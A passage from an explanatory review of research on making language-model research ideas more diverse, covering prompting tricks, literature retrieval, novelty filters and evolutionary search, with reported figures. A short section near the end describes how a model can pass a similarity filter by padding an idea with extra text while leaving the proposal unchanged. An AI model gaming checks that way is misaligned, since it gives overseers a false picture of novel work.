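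In Terwiesch and colleagues' test, a similar prompt raised GPT-4o's average distance only from 0.679 to 0.698. When they instead had the model make each of 100 ideas bolder, twice over, the distance fell to 0.575. Many of the revisions added a scent to the product. The model evidently makes different products bolder in similar ways, so asking for boldness makes many ideas more alike unless the prompt also asks for them to differ from each other.

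These studies did not measure how revision affects quality. Revising ideas to make them bolder could easily make research proposals less feasible. Feasibility matters less for one-sentence product ideas that nobody has to build.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias appears in the previous section, designed a prompt called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with an estimated probability, instead of asking for one answer many times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee and their probabilities. Asking for a distribution requires the model to give more than one joke, whereas asking for a single joke tends to return its most likely one.

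The program can then draw one answer according to the stated probabilities. For an idea pool, keeping the whole list makes more sense, because drawing by probability would favour the common ideas again.

The method asks the model both to write a list of answers and to estimate their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with a prompt that asks for all the answers without probabilities. On a set of simple questions, lists of up to 100 answers from GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage without probabilities and 87.2% with them. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking for probabilities added little or nothing, so most of the method's benefit probably comes from having the model write its answers together.

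That fits the poor result from separate GPT-4o sessions. But showing a model its earlier output seems to help only up to a point, because Si and colleagues' model was given the titles of its earlier ideas and still repeated itself heavily over 4,000 seeds. The coverage of simple questions also doesn't measure quality, or show how a model would do on tasks as open as planning research.

### Thinking in other languages

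*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tests how the language a model reasons in affects the variety of its answers. Xu and Zhang started the reasoning with the phrase "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and let the model continue. A second phrase switched the final answer back to English. They put 100 open-ended questions to four models, with 15 answers per question, and had another model group equivalent answers. The table shows the average number of different answers out of 15.

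| Model | Reasoning in English | Average of 14 other languages | One answer from each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

Mixing the languages gave about two more distinct answers per question than English alone. The advantage grew when Xu and Zhang sampled up to 200 answers from Qwen3-8B using about 100 languages. On a second set of questions, the gains were smaller, and switching from English to another language made almost no difference on average for Qwen3-32B.

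The further a language's internal representations were from those of English, the more varied the output, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 across the four models. Xu and Zhang interpret this as evidence that each language leads the model into a different region of its thinking. Another possible explanation is that the model is less proficient in the distant languages and makes more random choices in them.

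GPT-4o mini rated the quality of the answers out of 100. The average for other languages was 1.0 to 2.2 points below English, which suggests that most of the variety did not come from bad answers. Some losses were larger, though. Hebrew was among the best languages for variety, but with the DeepSeek model it lowered quality from 95.8 to 89.2.

The questions were general, and a language model rating short answers is very different from an expert judging a research plan. Switching away from English might also hurt results more on specialist topics, because much of the technical literature is in English. The method requires control over the start of the model's reasoning, which is straightforward with downloadable models but often impossible with closed ones.

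### Planning directions before writing

Generating ideas in one long session is slow, so large systems often send many requests in parallel, each without access to the ideas from the others. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for ways to make such ideas differ without showing the model any earlier ones, an approach they call anchorless diversification. They tested it on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 answers in each pool.

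The method that uses the least compute adds one sentence to the prompt, asking for an answer unlike others the same task might produce. The other method first asks the model to propose five broad directions, then divides the 150 requests equally among them and requires each request to stay within its direction. For the uncertainty topic, the directions might include asking the model again, examining its internals, retraining it and using outside help.

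For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues also generated a full set of drafts and had the model rewrite each one after seeing one or two others. The table shows how much each method raised the average distance relative to a plain request.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Five directions and the instruction | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
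| Best method using other drafts | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The five directions did at least as well as rewriting and used far fewer tokens. For GPT-5.4, they used about 1.6 times as many tokens as a plain request, while the rewriting method that showed the model two other drafts used 3.7 times as many. The single instruction used only 1.1 times as many. Including the same three representative drafts in every request was less effective, perhaps because responses that avoid the same few ideas can still resemble each other.

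Average distance makes the planning method's ideas look more diverse than they are, though. Five tight groups can have a high average distance even if each group is full of repeats, as the first section showed with points stacked in the corners of a square. The rewriting methods scored higher on the average distance to the nearest neighbour, which detects such repeats. A lab that used planned directions would still need to remove near-duplicates within each one.

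Quality did not fall on the automatic measures, and the instruction alone raised it by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the measures for stories and unusual uses score creativity, so an odd answer may do well without being useful. The measure for slogans gives higher scores to slogans that avoid phrases found in the others, which is nearly the same as measuring diversity again. The main results held when Ibrahim and colleagues left the slogans out, but no humans rated the answers.

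For research ideas, the results would depend heavily on the planning call. It spreads the requests evenly over the directions the model can generate, so a familiar approach can't crowd out the other four. But the directions come from the same model, and if the most promising approach isn't among them, all 150 requests are likely to miss it.

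## Experiments that change the literature the model reads

Published papers can introduce approaches that a model wouldn't produce on its own, and many systems retrieve papers before generating ideas. But these systems also criticise, rank and revise the ideas, so it is hard to tell what the papers contribute. Wang and colleagues, whose test of reasoning modes was described earlier, designed their main experiment to isolate the papers' effect.

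### Five ways of choosing eight papers

Wang and colleagues collected 24,836 papers on 15 machine learning topics, such as reinforcement learning and interpretability. The papers first appeared online between January and July 2026. The researchers compared five strategies for choosing a literature set of eight papers from this collection, and gave the model only titles and abstracts.

| Strategy | How it chooses the eight papers |
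|---|---|
| Closest to the topic | Random draw from the 100 papers whose embeddings are most similar to the topic's |
| Most cited | Random draw from the 100 most cited papers on the topic |
| Shared entities | Papers that are close in meaning, mention the same methods or datasets, or often appear together in reference lists |
| Core paper | One paper and up to seven of its references |
| Chain | Two chains of up to four papers, each following references back and citations forward |

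Wang and colleagues used ten literature sets for each topic and strategy. Each model wrote five ideas per set, in separate requests, and they compared the resulting 50 ideas with 50 from a prompt that gave only the topic. Ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) produced 45,000 ideas in all. The main comparison uses the four models from 2025 because they were released before the 2026 papers came out.

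### Narrower within a set, wider across sets

Diversity within a set is the average cosine distance among the five ideas written from the same eight papers, and diversity across sets is the same average over all 50 ideas on the topic. When the model is given no papers, every idea comes from the same prompt, so the two measures coincide.

Compared with giving the model no literature, all five strategies reduced diversity within a set, by 5.6% to 17.9%. Four raised diversity across sets, by 10.2% to 18.1%, while the chain strategy lowered it by only 0.8%.

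For example, one set of papers on getting a chatbot to state how sure it is might be mostly about comparing repeated answers, and another about the chatbot's internal activity. If the model writes five ideas after reading the first set, they will probably all involve repeated answers, a narrower range than it would produce with no papers. But the two sets lead the model to different ideas, so the combined pool is broader.

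The chain strategy produced the most similar literature sets, with an average distance of 0.046 between their centres, compared with 0.066 to 0.115 for the other strategies. This may be due more to the collection than to following citations. The papers all came from the same seven months, so few of them can have cited each other. When a chain ran out, the program filled the set with the papers closest to the topic, so many sets probably shared the same filler papers.

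The further apart the literature sets were, the more diverse the ideas were across them, with a correlation of 0.50 after accounting for topic and strategy.

The results varied by topic. In reinforcement learning, all five strategies raised diversity and lowered quality, while in scientific and cognitive applications, all five lowered diversity and raised quality. Average quality hardly changed, at 5.83 out of 10 without papers in the prompt and between 5.72 and 5.91 with them, but a model judge rated the ideas generated with papers as slightly more significant and less feasible.

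### Tracing an idea to its papers

Wang and colleagues used leave-one-out attribution to find out why ideas from the same set resemble each other. They removed each of an idea's eight papers in turn to measure how much the idea depended on it.

The model writes an idea from all eight papers. The program then feeds the text back to the model and records, at every position, the probability the model gives each possible next token. Next, it removes one paper from the prompt and records the probabilities again for the same text. If the paper mattered, the probabilities change.

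The program measures each change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, this ranges from 0, when two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Suppose the next word is "route" with probability 0.8 and "steer" with probability 0.2 when the model reads all eight papers. If removing a paper swaps these probabilities, the divergence is 0.28. If removing it changes them only to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.01.

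Every idea has four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. For each part, the program averages the divergence over the tokens for each of the eight papers, then converts the eight averages into shares that add up to 100%. The paper with the largest share is the leading paper for that part.

One or two papers led all four parts in 79.3% of ideas, and a single paper led all four in 39.5%. If the leading papers were random and independent, these figures would be about 10% and 0.2%. Some concentration is expected because the parts of an idea belong together, but the same leading papers also recurred across different ideas. For a given part, two ideas from the same set had the same leading paper about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

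In one example, Gemma 4 wrote five ideas from a set of papers that included LangFlow, which generates text by gradually refining noise, and TraceRouter, which blocks harmful output by cutting pathways inside a model. TraceRouter was the main source of the core idea in four of the five, and LangFlow was the main source in the fifth. The third idea proposes applying a TraceRouter-style intervention to models like LangFlow, a kind of combination that Chen, Zhao and Cohan often found in model ideas.

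LangFlow and TraceRouter were also the first two papers in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, whichever came first still received 21.7% to 34.5% of the attribution, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. The prompt listed the papers in a given set in the same order for every idea, so some of the recurrence comes from position rather than content. Shuffling the papers before each request is easy and might make the ideas a little more varied, although nobody has tested this.

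The method has some weaknesses. If two papers describe the same technique, removing either one changes little, because the other is still there. The leading paper's margin can also be trivial: for one idea, the top two shares were 36.73% and 36.63%. The scores are still informative, though. When the researchers asked the model which papers it had used for an idea, it listed the leading paper 78% of the time. Its list for a different idea from the same set included that paper 53% of the time.

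### Do varied sources produce varied ideas?

Wang and colleagues also had the models write 20 ideas per literature set on five of the topics. Groups of ideas were more diverse when the ideas differed more in which papers their core depended on, with a correlation of 0.70.

This doesn't show that varying the sources makes the ideas more varied. The attribution scores come from the finished ideas, so differences between the ideas could instead be causing the differences in the scores. Two versions of the same idea will depend on the same papers because they are the same idea, and different ideas will usually depend on different papers. A third factor could also raise both measures, such as a literature set whose eight papers have little in common.

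In one side experiment that gives reason for caution, the model had to name its sources while writing. The average idea then had 2.01 different leading papers instead of 1.75, but ideas from the same set became 10% more alike. Neither change was statistically significant, and each idea can use more papers without different ideas using different papers. A direct test would be to tell the model to base each idea on a different one of the eight papers and check whether diversity rises.

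### Retrieval's advantage in newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2026 versions of the same four model families. The table shows the average effect of the five strategies compared with no literature.

| | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on diversity across sets | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| Effect on quality (10-point scale) | −0.17 | +0.08 |

On average, the diversity advantage of giving models papers disappeared with the newer models, mainly because they wrote more varied ideas without papers. A small quality advantage appeared because quality fell by only 0.09 points with papers, compared with 0.34 without them.

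Qwen and GLM accounted for most of both changes. The quality effect barely moved for Gemma, and the diversity advantage grew slightly for Nemotron. The quality scores are also uncertain, because they correlated at only 0.31 with the average rating of three PhD students on 20 ideas.

Other results suggest that retrieval still helps newer models. With reasoning on, the 2026 models' ideas were 2.5% to 5.9% more diverse across sets with literature than without it, for every strategy except the chain. Three closed models also gained diversity with most strategies.

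| Diversity across sets | No literature | Closest to the topic | Most cited | Core paper | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.273 | 0.328 | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.314 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.359 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.378 | 0.371 | 0.332 |

The table leaves out the shared-entities strategy because its results for these models look wrong. Its diversity is almost the same across sets as within a set (0.224 and 0.223 for GPT-5.6 Luna), as if all the ideas on a topic had come from the same eight papers. If the comparison between 2025 and 2026 had the same problem, it would understate retrieval's advantage in both years. The 2025 average of +0.015 does look low, given that four of the five strategies raised diversity by at least 10%.

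The quality advantage did not extend to all the closed models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored highest with no literature. To know whether retrieval helps, a lab will have to test it on the model it plans to use.

### Why one topic gives duplicates and many papers give variety

The difference between sets may help explain an apparent conflict between two earlier results. Si and colleagues found that only about 5% of their 4,000 seed ideas per topic were distinct, but Tang and Yang found that model ideas were only 7.5% less spread out than human papers.

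The models in these studies read very different amounts of literature. When Si and colleagues included papers in a prompt, they drew ten from the same twenty. Two draws share five papers on average, and each paper appeared in the prompts for about 1,000 of the model's 4,000 seed ideas. Tang and Yang used 11,520 different sets of five papers. Their run totals imply that each combination of a system and an open model used each set only once, though most of the systems could also search for more papers.

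Si and colleagues drew thousands of ideas from nearly the same literature, while Tang and Yang drew one idea per system and model from each of thousands of sets of starting papers. If ideas stay close to their starting papers, as Tang and Yang found, this second design will produce a wide spread of ideas even if the model adds little variety. A program that copied one of the five papers in each set at random would match the breadth of the human papers, because the human papers in that comparison were the starting papers.

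Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, tested this explanation directly, although on stories, poems, arguments and general questions instead of research ideas. They gave the model a different short outline for each answer, specifying things like tone, perspective and focus. They then split the variety of the answers, measured as entropy, into two parts:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + H(Y | X, Z)

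Here X is the prompt, Z the outline and Y the answer. The first term on the right is the variety that comes from changing the outline, and the second is the variety that remains when the outline is fixed. On one set of everyday requests, the total variety for a small Qwen model was 2.98, of which 1.74 came from the outlines. The method tends to overestimate the total, and therefore the outlines' contribution.

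Answers varied less with a single fixed outline than with a plain request, but they varied more with many outlines. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with papers. Zhang, Xin and Zhong also made the outlines more alike by forcing them to share one or more features, and the diversity of the answers fell in proportion. This provides the causal evidence that the 0.70 correlation lacks, but for outlines rather than papers.

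However, the input has to be informative. When the model had to start from a random string of characters, differences between the strings led to almost no differences between the answers. Random sonnets were similarly unhelpful in the previous section's product experiments.

Varied inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies of research ideas also used different measures. Si and colleagues counted near-duplicates, while Tang and Yang averaged distances, and an average can hide many repeats. Suppose a pool of 4,000 consists of 200 ideas, each written 20 times. If two versions of the same idea are 0.1 apart and different ideas are 0.4 apart, 95% of the pool are near-duplicates at the usual threshold. But each entry shares its idea with only 19 of the 3,999 others, so the average distance is 0.399, compared with 0.400 if there were no repeats.

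Tang and Yang's pool could therefore contain many repeats without their breadth score showing it.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan provide another reason for doubt. Their models also read different papers for each idea, but every model still relied on bridges far more than people did, according to the study's category labels. Giving the models summaries of the full papers did not reduce this reliance. Changing the papers apparently changes an idea's topic much more than it changes the kind of move the model makes.

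Wang and colleagues' experiment is the most useful here because it changes the papers but not the measure. Using different literature sets broadened the pool, which supports the explanation based on inputs, but the gain was at most 18%. Wang and colleagues also used average distance, so it's unclear how many near-duplicates the varied sets prevented. Most likely, varied papers supply a real part of the variety in Tang and Yang's pool, and the choice of measure greatly exaggerates the contrast with Si and colleagues. Counting near-duplicates in both kinds of pool with the same embedding model would show how much each contributes.

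### A few ideas from each of many sets

For a lab, the practical rule is to generate a few ideas from each of many dissimilar literature sets. Wang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how many sets are worthwhile. In a pool of 50 ideas with five per set, only 100 of the 1,225 pairs come from the same set. If W is the average distance between ideas from the same set and B the average between ideas from different sets, a pool of N ideas with k per set has an average distance of

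B − (B − W)(k − 1)/(N − 1)

With the core-paper strategy, the average distance between the ideas' motivations was 0.274 within a set and 0.369 across all 50 ideas, so B is about 0.377. The table applies the formula to other ways of dividing 50 ideas, assuming that any additional sets would differ from each other as much as the original ten did.

| Literature sets | Ideas per set | Average distance between motivations |
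|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.274 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.327 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.358 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.369 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.377 |

Most of the gain in average distance comes from the first few sets. Going from ten to fifty adds very little, though it could still prevent many near-duplicates, which barely affect the average. It also takes almost no extra compute, because each request has to include eight abstracts anyway.

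Making the sets dissimilar is the harder part, because models tend to look for inspiration in nearby fields. In *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration* (2026), a system free to choose outside sources mostly stayed within computer science. The normalized entropy of the fields it drew on was 0.326, compared with 0.682 for a system that guided the model towards other disciplines.

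Existing search tools are also bad at finding papers from other fields whose ideas could transfer. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) tested them on 1,300 queries across 26 fields, and the tools built for scientific literature did worse on average than general-purpose ones.

Precise targeting may not be necessary. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (Choi and Song, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 30 research problems under four conditions. In three of them, the model also received short summaries of methods from other papers, taken from the problem's own area of machine learning, from a targeted search across seven areas, or from a random draw. In the fourth, it received no summaries. A model judge then compared the proposals in pairs and picked the more novel one in each pair.

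The targeted search produced more novel ideas than no summaries on 60% of the problems, than summaries from the same area on 67%, and than random summaries on only 47%. With 30 problems, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the test didn't measure diversity. The model also used the random summaries less. On 8 of the 30 problems it credited one that it hadn't used, compared with 1 of 30 after the targeted search. Random papers are therefore a reasonable and simple way to make sets of ideas differ, but some will have no effect.

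Larger and broader collections of papers may also delay repetition. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws on a linked database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. Without the database, the system's hypotheses became less diverse as it generated more of them. Other systems, including *FlowPIE* (2026), search for new papers while developing an idea instead of having all the papers chosen in advance.

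A lab that fixes its literature sets in advance can embed the papers, compare the centres of the sets, and replace any set that is too close to an earlier one before generating any ideas. It will still need to remove near-duplicates from the combined pool of ideas, because a model can propose the same method after reading quite different papers.

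## Systems that filter for novelty and try again

Removing near-duplicates only makes a pool smaller. In some systems, when a new idea is too close to something that already exists, the model instead revises it or writes another, and a program checks the result again. This repeats until an idea passes or the budget runs out.

### Two filters with different jobs

A novelty filter can compare an idea with the rest of the pool or with published papers. The ten language-switching chatbot projects from the first section would all pass a filter that checks published papers, but one that checks the pool would keep only one of them. A filter that checks only the pool would also keep a copy of a published paper if no earlier idea in the pool resembled it.

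Rejecting repeats does not produce new ideas either. In the earlier example of a model that draws from 200 ideas with unequal odds, 6.6% of drafts are new after 1,000 draws, so the model writes about 15 drafts for each one that passes. After 4,000 draws, it writes about 500 for each. To do better, the loop must change something before the next attempt, such as the papers the model reads or the idea it starts from.

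### Revising an idea until it is far enough from published work

*SciMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) uses an early loop of this kind. The model receives a short description of a research problem, a term to focus on and some related methods from other papers, and it writes a one-sentence idea. A program then finds the 20 most similar ideas in a collection of published papers. If any of them has a cosine similarity to the new idea above 0.6, the model receives the overlapping ideas and must suggest something significantly different. The loop stops when all 20 fall below the threshold.

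One problem was how to find the boundaries between units of speech so that a system can translate while someone is still talking. The first idea was a model that predicts pauses. After one round, the idea combined acoustic and linguistic features. After two rounds, it also included attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning, and had been named "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection".

Five annotators compared ideas before and after revision on 70 problems. In the best version of the system, which used GPT-4, 88.9% of the revised ideas were substantially different from the originals, but only 55.6% were more novel. A second round made 57.8% of the remaining ideas more novel. Removing the related methods from the prompt lowered the first-round share of more novel ideas only slightly, to 54.4%, so almost all of the gain came from comparing ideas with published work.

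The gain may be partly superficial. The first revision added about 23 new terms per idea, not counting generic words, and a longer idea gives annotators more to call new. The additions were often the same fashionable techniques, including graph models, adaptive methods and combinations of several data types. In a separate test, annotators judged the original paper's idea significantly more novel and technically detailed than GPT-4's in 85% of comparisons.

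The annotators judged ideas one at a time, so the study has no count of distinct ideas. If every revision adds a graph model and reinforcement learning, this kind of filter could make each idea more novel but narrow the pool.

### Planning the next search

In *Nova*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) change the literature the model reads between rounds. Their system starts with one paper and 15 seed ideas. For each idea in each round, the model plans which fields to search, reads the papers it finds, writes ten new ideas and keeps three. Three rounds turn 15 ideas into 405. A program then sorts these into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each to produce the final pool.

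Hu and colleagues report 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas with this method as without it. They count an idea as unique if its similarity to the others is below 0.8, and as novel if a language model finds no similar idea in the ten most relevant papers. They also removed parts of the system and counted the unique novel ideas again.

| Version | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
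| Retrieval without planning | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| No planning or retrieval | 30.6 | 31.35 |

Retrieval helped, but without planning it had almost stopped adding ideas by the third round. A search based on an existing idea tends to find papers close to it. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe this as a general limit of similarity search, which keeps a model near well-known clusters of work. Planned searches delay the problem but don't remove it, since even the full system showed no steady increase after three rounds.

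The comparison with other systems is less reliable than the ablation. More than 80% of Nova's final ideas were unique, a much higher share than for its three competitors. But Nova took one idea from each of 100 clusters, which removes many near-duplicates by itself, and the competitors ran without that step.

Ten experts also picked the four best and four worst of 20 ideas on each of 20 topics, with five ideas coming from each of four systems. Nova supplied 37.5% of the best ideas and 17.5% of the worst, compared with the 25% of each expected if the systems were equally good. This is good evidence that the extra searching did not ruin quality, but the experts did not check how many of the ideas were distinct.

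### A network of concepts

In *Deep Ideation*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2025) have the model move through a network of research concepts instead of searching for papers. They extracted keywords from about 100,000 papers at ten AI conferences and linked any two that appear in the same paper. For each link, a language model summarises how the papers connect the two concepts.

The model starts with a few keywords, examines their neighbours, adds one and writes an idea. A record of earlier attempts, called the idea stack, remains available to the model. Once the keyword set is full, the model either replaces a keyword or rewrites the idea. After each attempt, a critic, a small model trained on real conference reviews, comments on novelty and feasibility.

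The full system scored 3.82 out of 5 on the average of novelty and feasibility, compared with 3.71 without the replacement step and 3.59 without the critic. Language models gave the main scores, but 54 researchers also preferred the full system to six others. None of these scores measures how many distinct ideas the system produces. The design could even reduce variety, because a new keyword must already appear in a paper with an existing one, and the critic favours what reviewers have liked before.

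### Evolving a whole pool

Deep Ideation improves one idea at a time, while an evolutionary system works on the whole pool, varying the ideas, combining some and selecting which to keep. *EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to research ideas, with a pool of up to 40.

In each round, a language model scores and ranks the ideas. The system then searches for closely related papers for the top 40%, in neighbouring topics for the middle 40%, and in distant fields for the bottom 20%. The model rewrites each idea using the search results, then combines pairs of ideas that are far apart. Finally, a program clusters all the new ideas and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cluster.

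Li and colleagues measure diversity as the share of ideas with no other idea above a similarity of 0.8. Diversity rose from 0.35 after the first round to 0.53 after the second and 0.55 after the third. In a pool of 40, 0.55 means 22 ideas had no near-duplicate. The number of distinct ideas would be somewhat higher, because the measure excludes both ideas in a matching pair.

| Version | Novelty | Diversity | Relative quality |
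|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Random pairs instead of distant ones | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| No combining of ideas | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Same kind of search for every idea | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Same kind of search and no combining | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Giving every idea the same kind of search cut novelty from 0.40 to 0.06 but barely changed diversity, so the two can vary separately. Diversity probably held steady because every version still kept only one idea per cluster. That rule may be responsible for most of the diversity, but Li and colleagues did not test the system without it.

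All the measures are automatic. Novelty is also easier to achieve than the name suggests. It is the share of ideas whose similarity to every reference paper supplied for the topic is below 0.4, and each topic has at most ten of these papers. An idea copied from any other paper would count as novel.

### One best idea per category

Clusters change from round to round. A quality-diversity system instead fixes the categories in advance and keeps an archive with the best idea found so far in each. The standard version is called MAP-Elites. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to evolve practice questions for training a model, gives a clear description of the loop. For research ideas, with a literature filter added, it would look like this:

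```
archive = one empty slot per category
put the seed ideas through the test marked *

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick an idea from the archive
    child  = ask the model to change parent
    if child matches a published paper:
        discard child
    else:
 *      slot = category of child
        if slot is empty or child scores higher than its occupant:
            put child in slot
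```

Suppose the topic is getting a language model to state how sure it is, and the categories are the four from the first section: asking again, looking inside the model, retraining it and bringing in outside help. The scores are invented.

| Idea | Category | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question and count matching answers | Asking again | 6 | Fills the slot |
| Paraphrase the question and compare answers | Asking again | 5 | Rejected |
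| Classify the model's internal activity | Looking inside | 3 | Fills the slot |
| Have a second model argue back | Outside help | 4 | Fills the slot |
| Translate the question and compare answers | Asking again | 7 | Replaces the first idea |

The archive ends with three different approaches, which score 7, 3 and 4. Keeping the three highest-scoring ideas instead would give scores of 7, 6 and 5, but all three ideas would be ways of asking again. Using the archive lowers the average score but keeps weaker approaches that later rounds may improve.

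How well such an archive works depends on its categories. *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes each idea by its theme, domain and method, which would make natural categories. But its lists of 682 themes, 633 domains and 866 methods allow about 374 million combinations, so almost every draft would land in an empty slot and drafts would rarely compete. With only four categories, two excellent ways of asking again would share a slot, and only one could be kept.

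Categories can also separate ideas that differ only in size. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts designs into slots by how many inputs they use and how complex the reward code is. Thirty candidates typically fill 15 to 20 slots, but a short and a long version of the same reward could fill two of them.

An archive can also use a language model to judge whether a new idea differs from its nearest neighbours. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves hypotheses about recommendations, an archive of this kind kept growing throughout the run, but its diversity, measured as mean pairwise distance, hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. The paper attributes this to later entries filling gaps inside the area the archive already covered.

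### When experiments choose the survivors

All of these loops need a score, and a language model usually provides it for research proposals. In some fields, a program can test each candidate instead. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), examines how such tests affect variety when the candidates are molecules, equations or algorithms.

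In an ordinary evolutionary search, the best-scoring candidates become the parents of the next round, so the pool fills up with similar candidates. On a task to find molecules that block a disease-linked protein, such a search ended with about 50 sufficiently different candidates, while EvoDiverse, a system from Wang, Shojaee and colleagues, ended with about 90 after the same number of tests. The tests were computer predictions, not laboratory experiments.

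EvoDiverse runs two populations. The cold one selects strictly by score and the hot one is more tolerant, so unusual candidates survive there for longer. From time to time, the program proposes to swap a cold candidate with a hot one. If h is the error of a candidate (lower is better), it accepts the swap with probability

min{1, exp(−c(h_hot − h_cold))}

where c is positive and depends on how much stricter the cold population is. A hot candidate with a lower error always moves to the cold side. If its error is higher by 1 and c is 1, it moves 37% of the time. Strong candidates therefore collect in the cold population without taking over the hot one.

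A puzzle about fitting 26 circles into a square, with the largest possible total radius, shows why the exchange matters.

| Search | Best total radius | Diversity of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations, frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two populations, no contact | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

Two isolated populations were almost as diverse as EvoDiverse but found the worst solution, and frequent unrestricted migration made the populations alike.

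The choice of which experiment to run next can also widen a search. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares a standard search with one that uses earlier evidence to make that choice. Removing duplicates raised the number of unique hypotheses in both searches, but only using earlier evidence to choose experiments made the hypotheses less similar on average. Letting the model update its beliefs had no clear effect on diversity by itself.

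Other systems write the results into the next prompt. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes a memory that sorts hypotheses into confirmed, refuted and uncertain. In *EvoScientist* (2026), a version without memory of promising directions or failed tests lost to the full system on novelty in 80% of comparisons and on feasibility in 83%. Those comparisons measure the quality of individual ideas. A memory of what worked could easily also narrow the pool, since it encourages the model to stay with confirmed approaches.

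Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, try to avoid this by using results only for selection. The model that proposes ideas receives a deliberately vague description of the task. Another model, trained on the results of earlier proposals, discards the half it predicts will do worst, and a program runs the rest. They tested the approach on 12 tasks in biology, spaceflight, machine learning and neuroscience.

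To measure originality, a language model sorted each set of 112 proposals into groups that express the same idea. A proposal in a group of size g scores 1 − log g / log 112, so one that stands alone scores 1. The average was 0.955 with the vague description and 0.926 with the full one, which correspond to typical groups of about 1.2 and 1.4 proposals. A simpler prompt from earlier work scored 0.598, or groups of nearly seven. Most of the gain in originality therefore came from the rest of the prompt, and hiding information added a little more.

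When Xu and colleagues added their method to an existing research system, the system's final score improved on all five tasks they tried. They tracked the best score over ten rounds, which can keep rising whether the pool is widening or narrowing. For searches guided by tests, the clearest evidence of how the pool changes is still the molecule experiment, in which ordinary selection narrowed it.

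### Passing the test by rewording

A model can satisfy a similarity filter by adding text to an idea while leaving the original proposal intact. As a rough approximation, the embedding of the padded idea is the original idea's vector plus a perpendicular vector for the added text. If the second vector is r times as long as the first, the padded idea's cosine similarity to the original is 1/√(1 + r²). The similarity falls to 0.8 when the second vector is three quarters as long as the first, and to 0.6, SciMON's threshold, when it is a third longer.

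Having a language model compare the ideas should help, but the model also misses repeats. Xu and colleagues asked five researchers with PhD-level training to check 150 pairs of proposals. The researchers judged 84% of the pairs the model had grouped together to be equivalent, but only 73% of the pairs it had separated to be distinct.

The second figure is a serious problem for the originality scores. If the separated pairs were a random sample, each proposal would share its mechanism with about 30 of the other 111, and originality would be nearer 0.3 than 0.95. The sample may have included too many difficult pairs, so the true error rate is probably lower. But even a low error rate matters, because nearly all pairs are in different groups.

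### Drifting towards odd but weak ideas

Rewarding distance can also push a model toward less useful ideas. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues generated 100 ideas from random combinations of theme, domain and method. The ideas scored 0.41 for diversity, compared with 0.29 for ideas from Si and colleagues' system, but only 0.05 for relevance to papers at a recent language conference, compared with 0.28. Some of the concepts came from other fields, so low relevance doesn't necessarily mean the ideas were poor.

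In its test, EvoGens had a relative quality of 0.21, slightly below the best competitor's 0.24, a difference of about one idea in 40. But a language model judged that quality from the text alone. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, reports that generated ideas often look weaker once somebody implements them.

Running the experiment is a better safeguard. Xu and colleagues' system produced one program that ranks genes by how strongly their activity forms a pattern across a slice of tissue. It borrows a method that chemists use to find the easiest path between two arrangements of atoms. The program scored 0.918, compared with 0.853 for the best existing method, even though it sounds like a forced analogy that a cautious reviewer would reject. On average, the top proposals written from vague descriptions performed at least as well as those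 written from full ones.

### Judges that miss prior work

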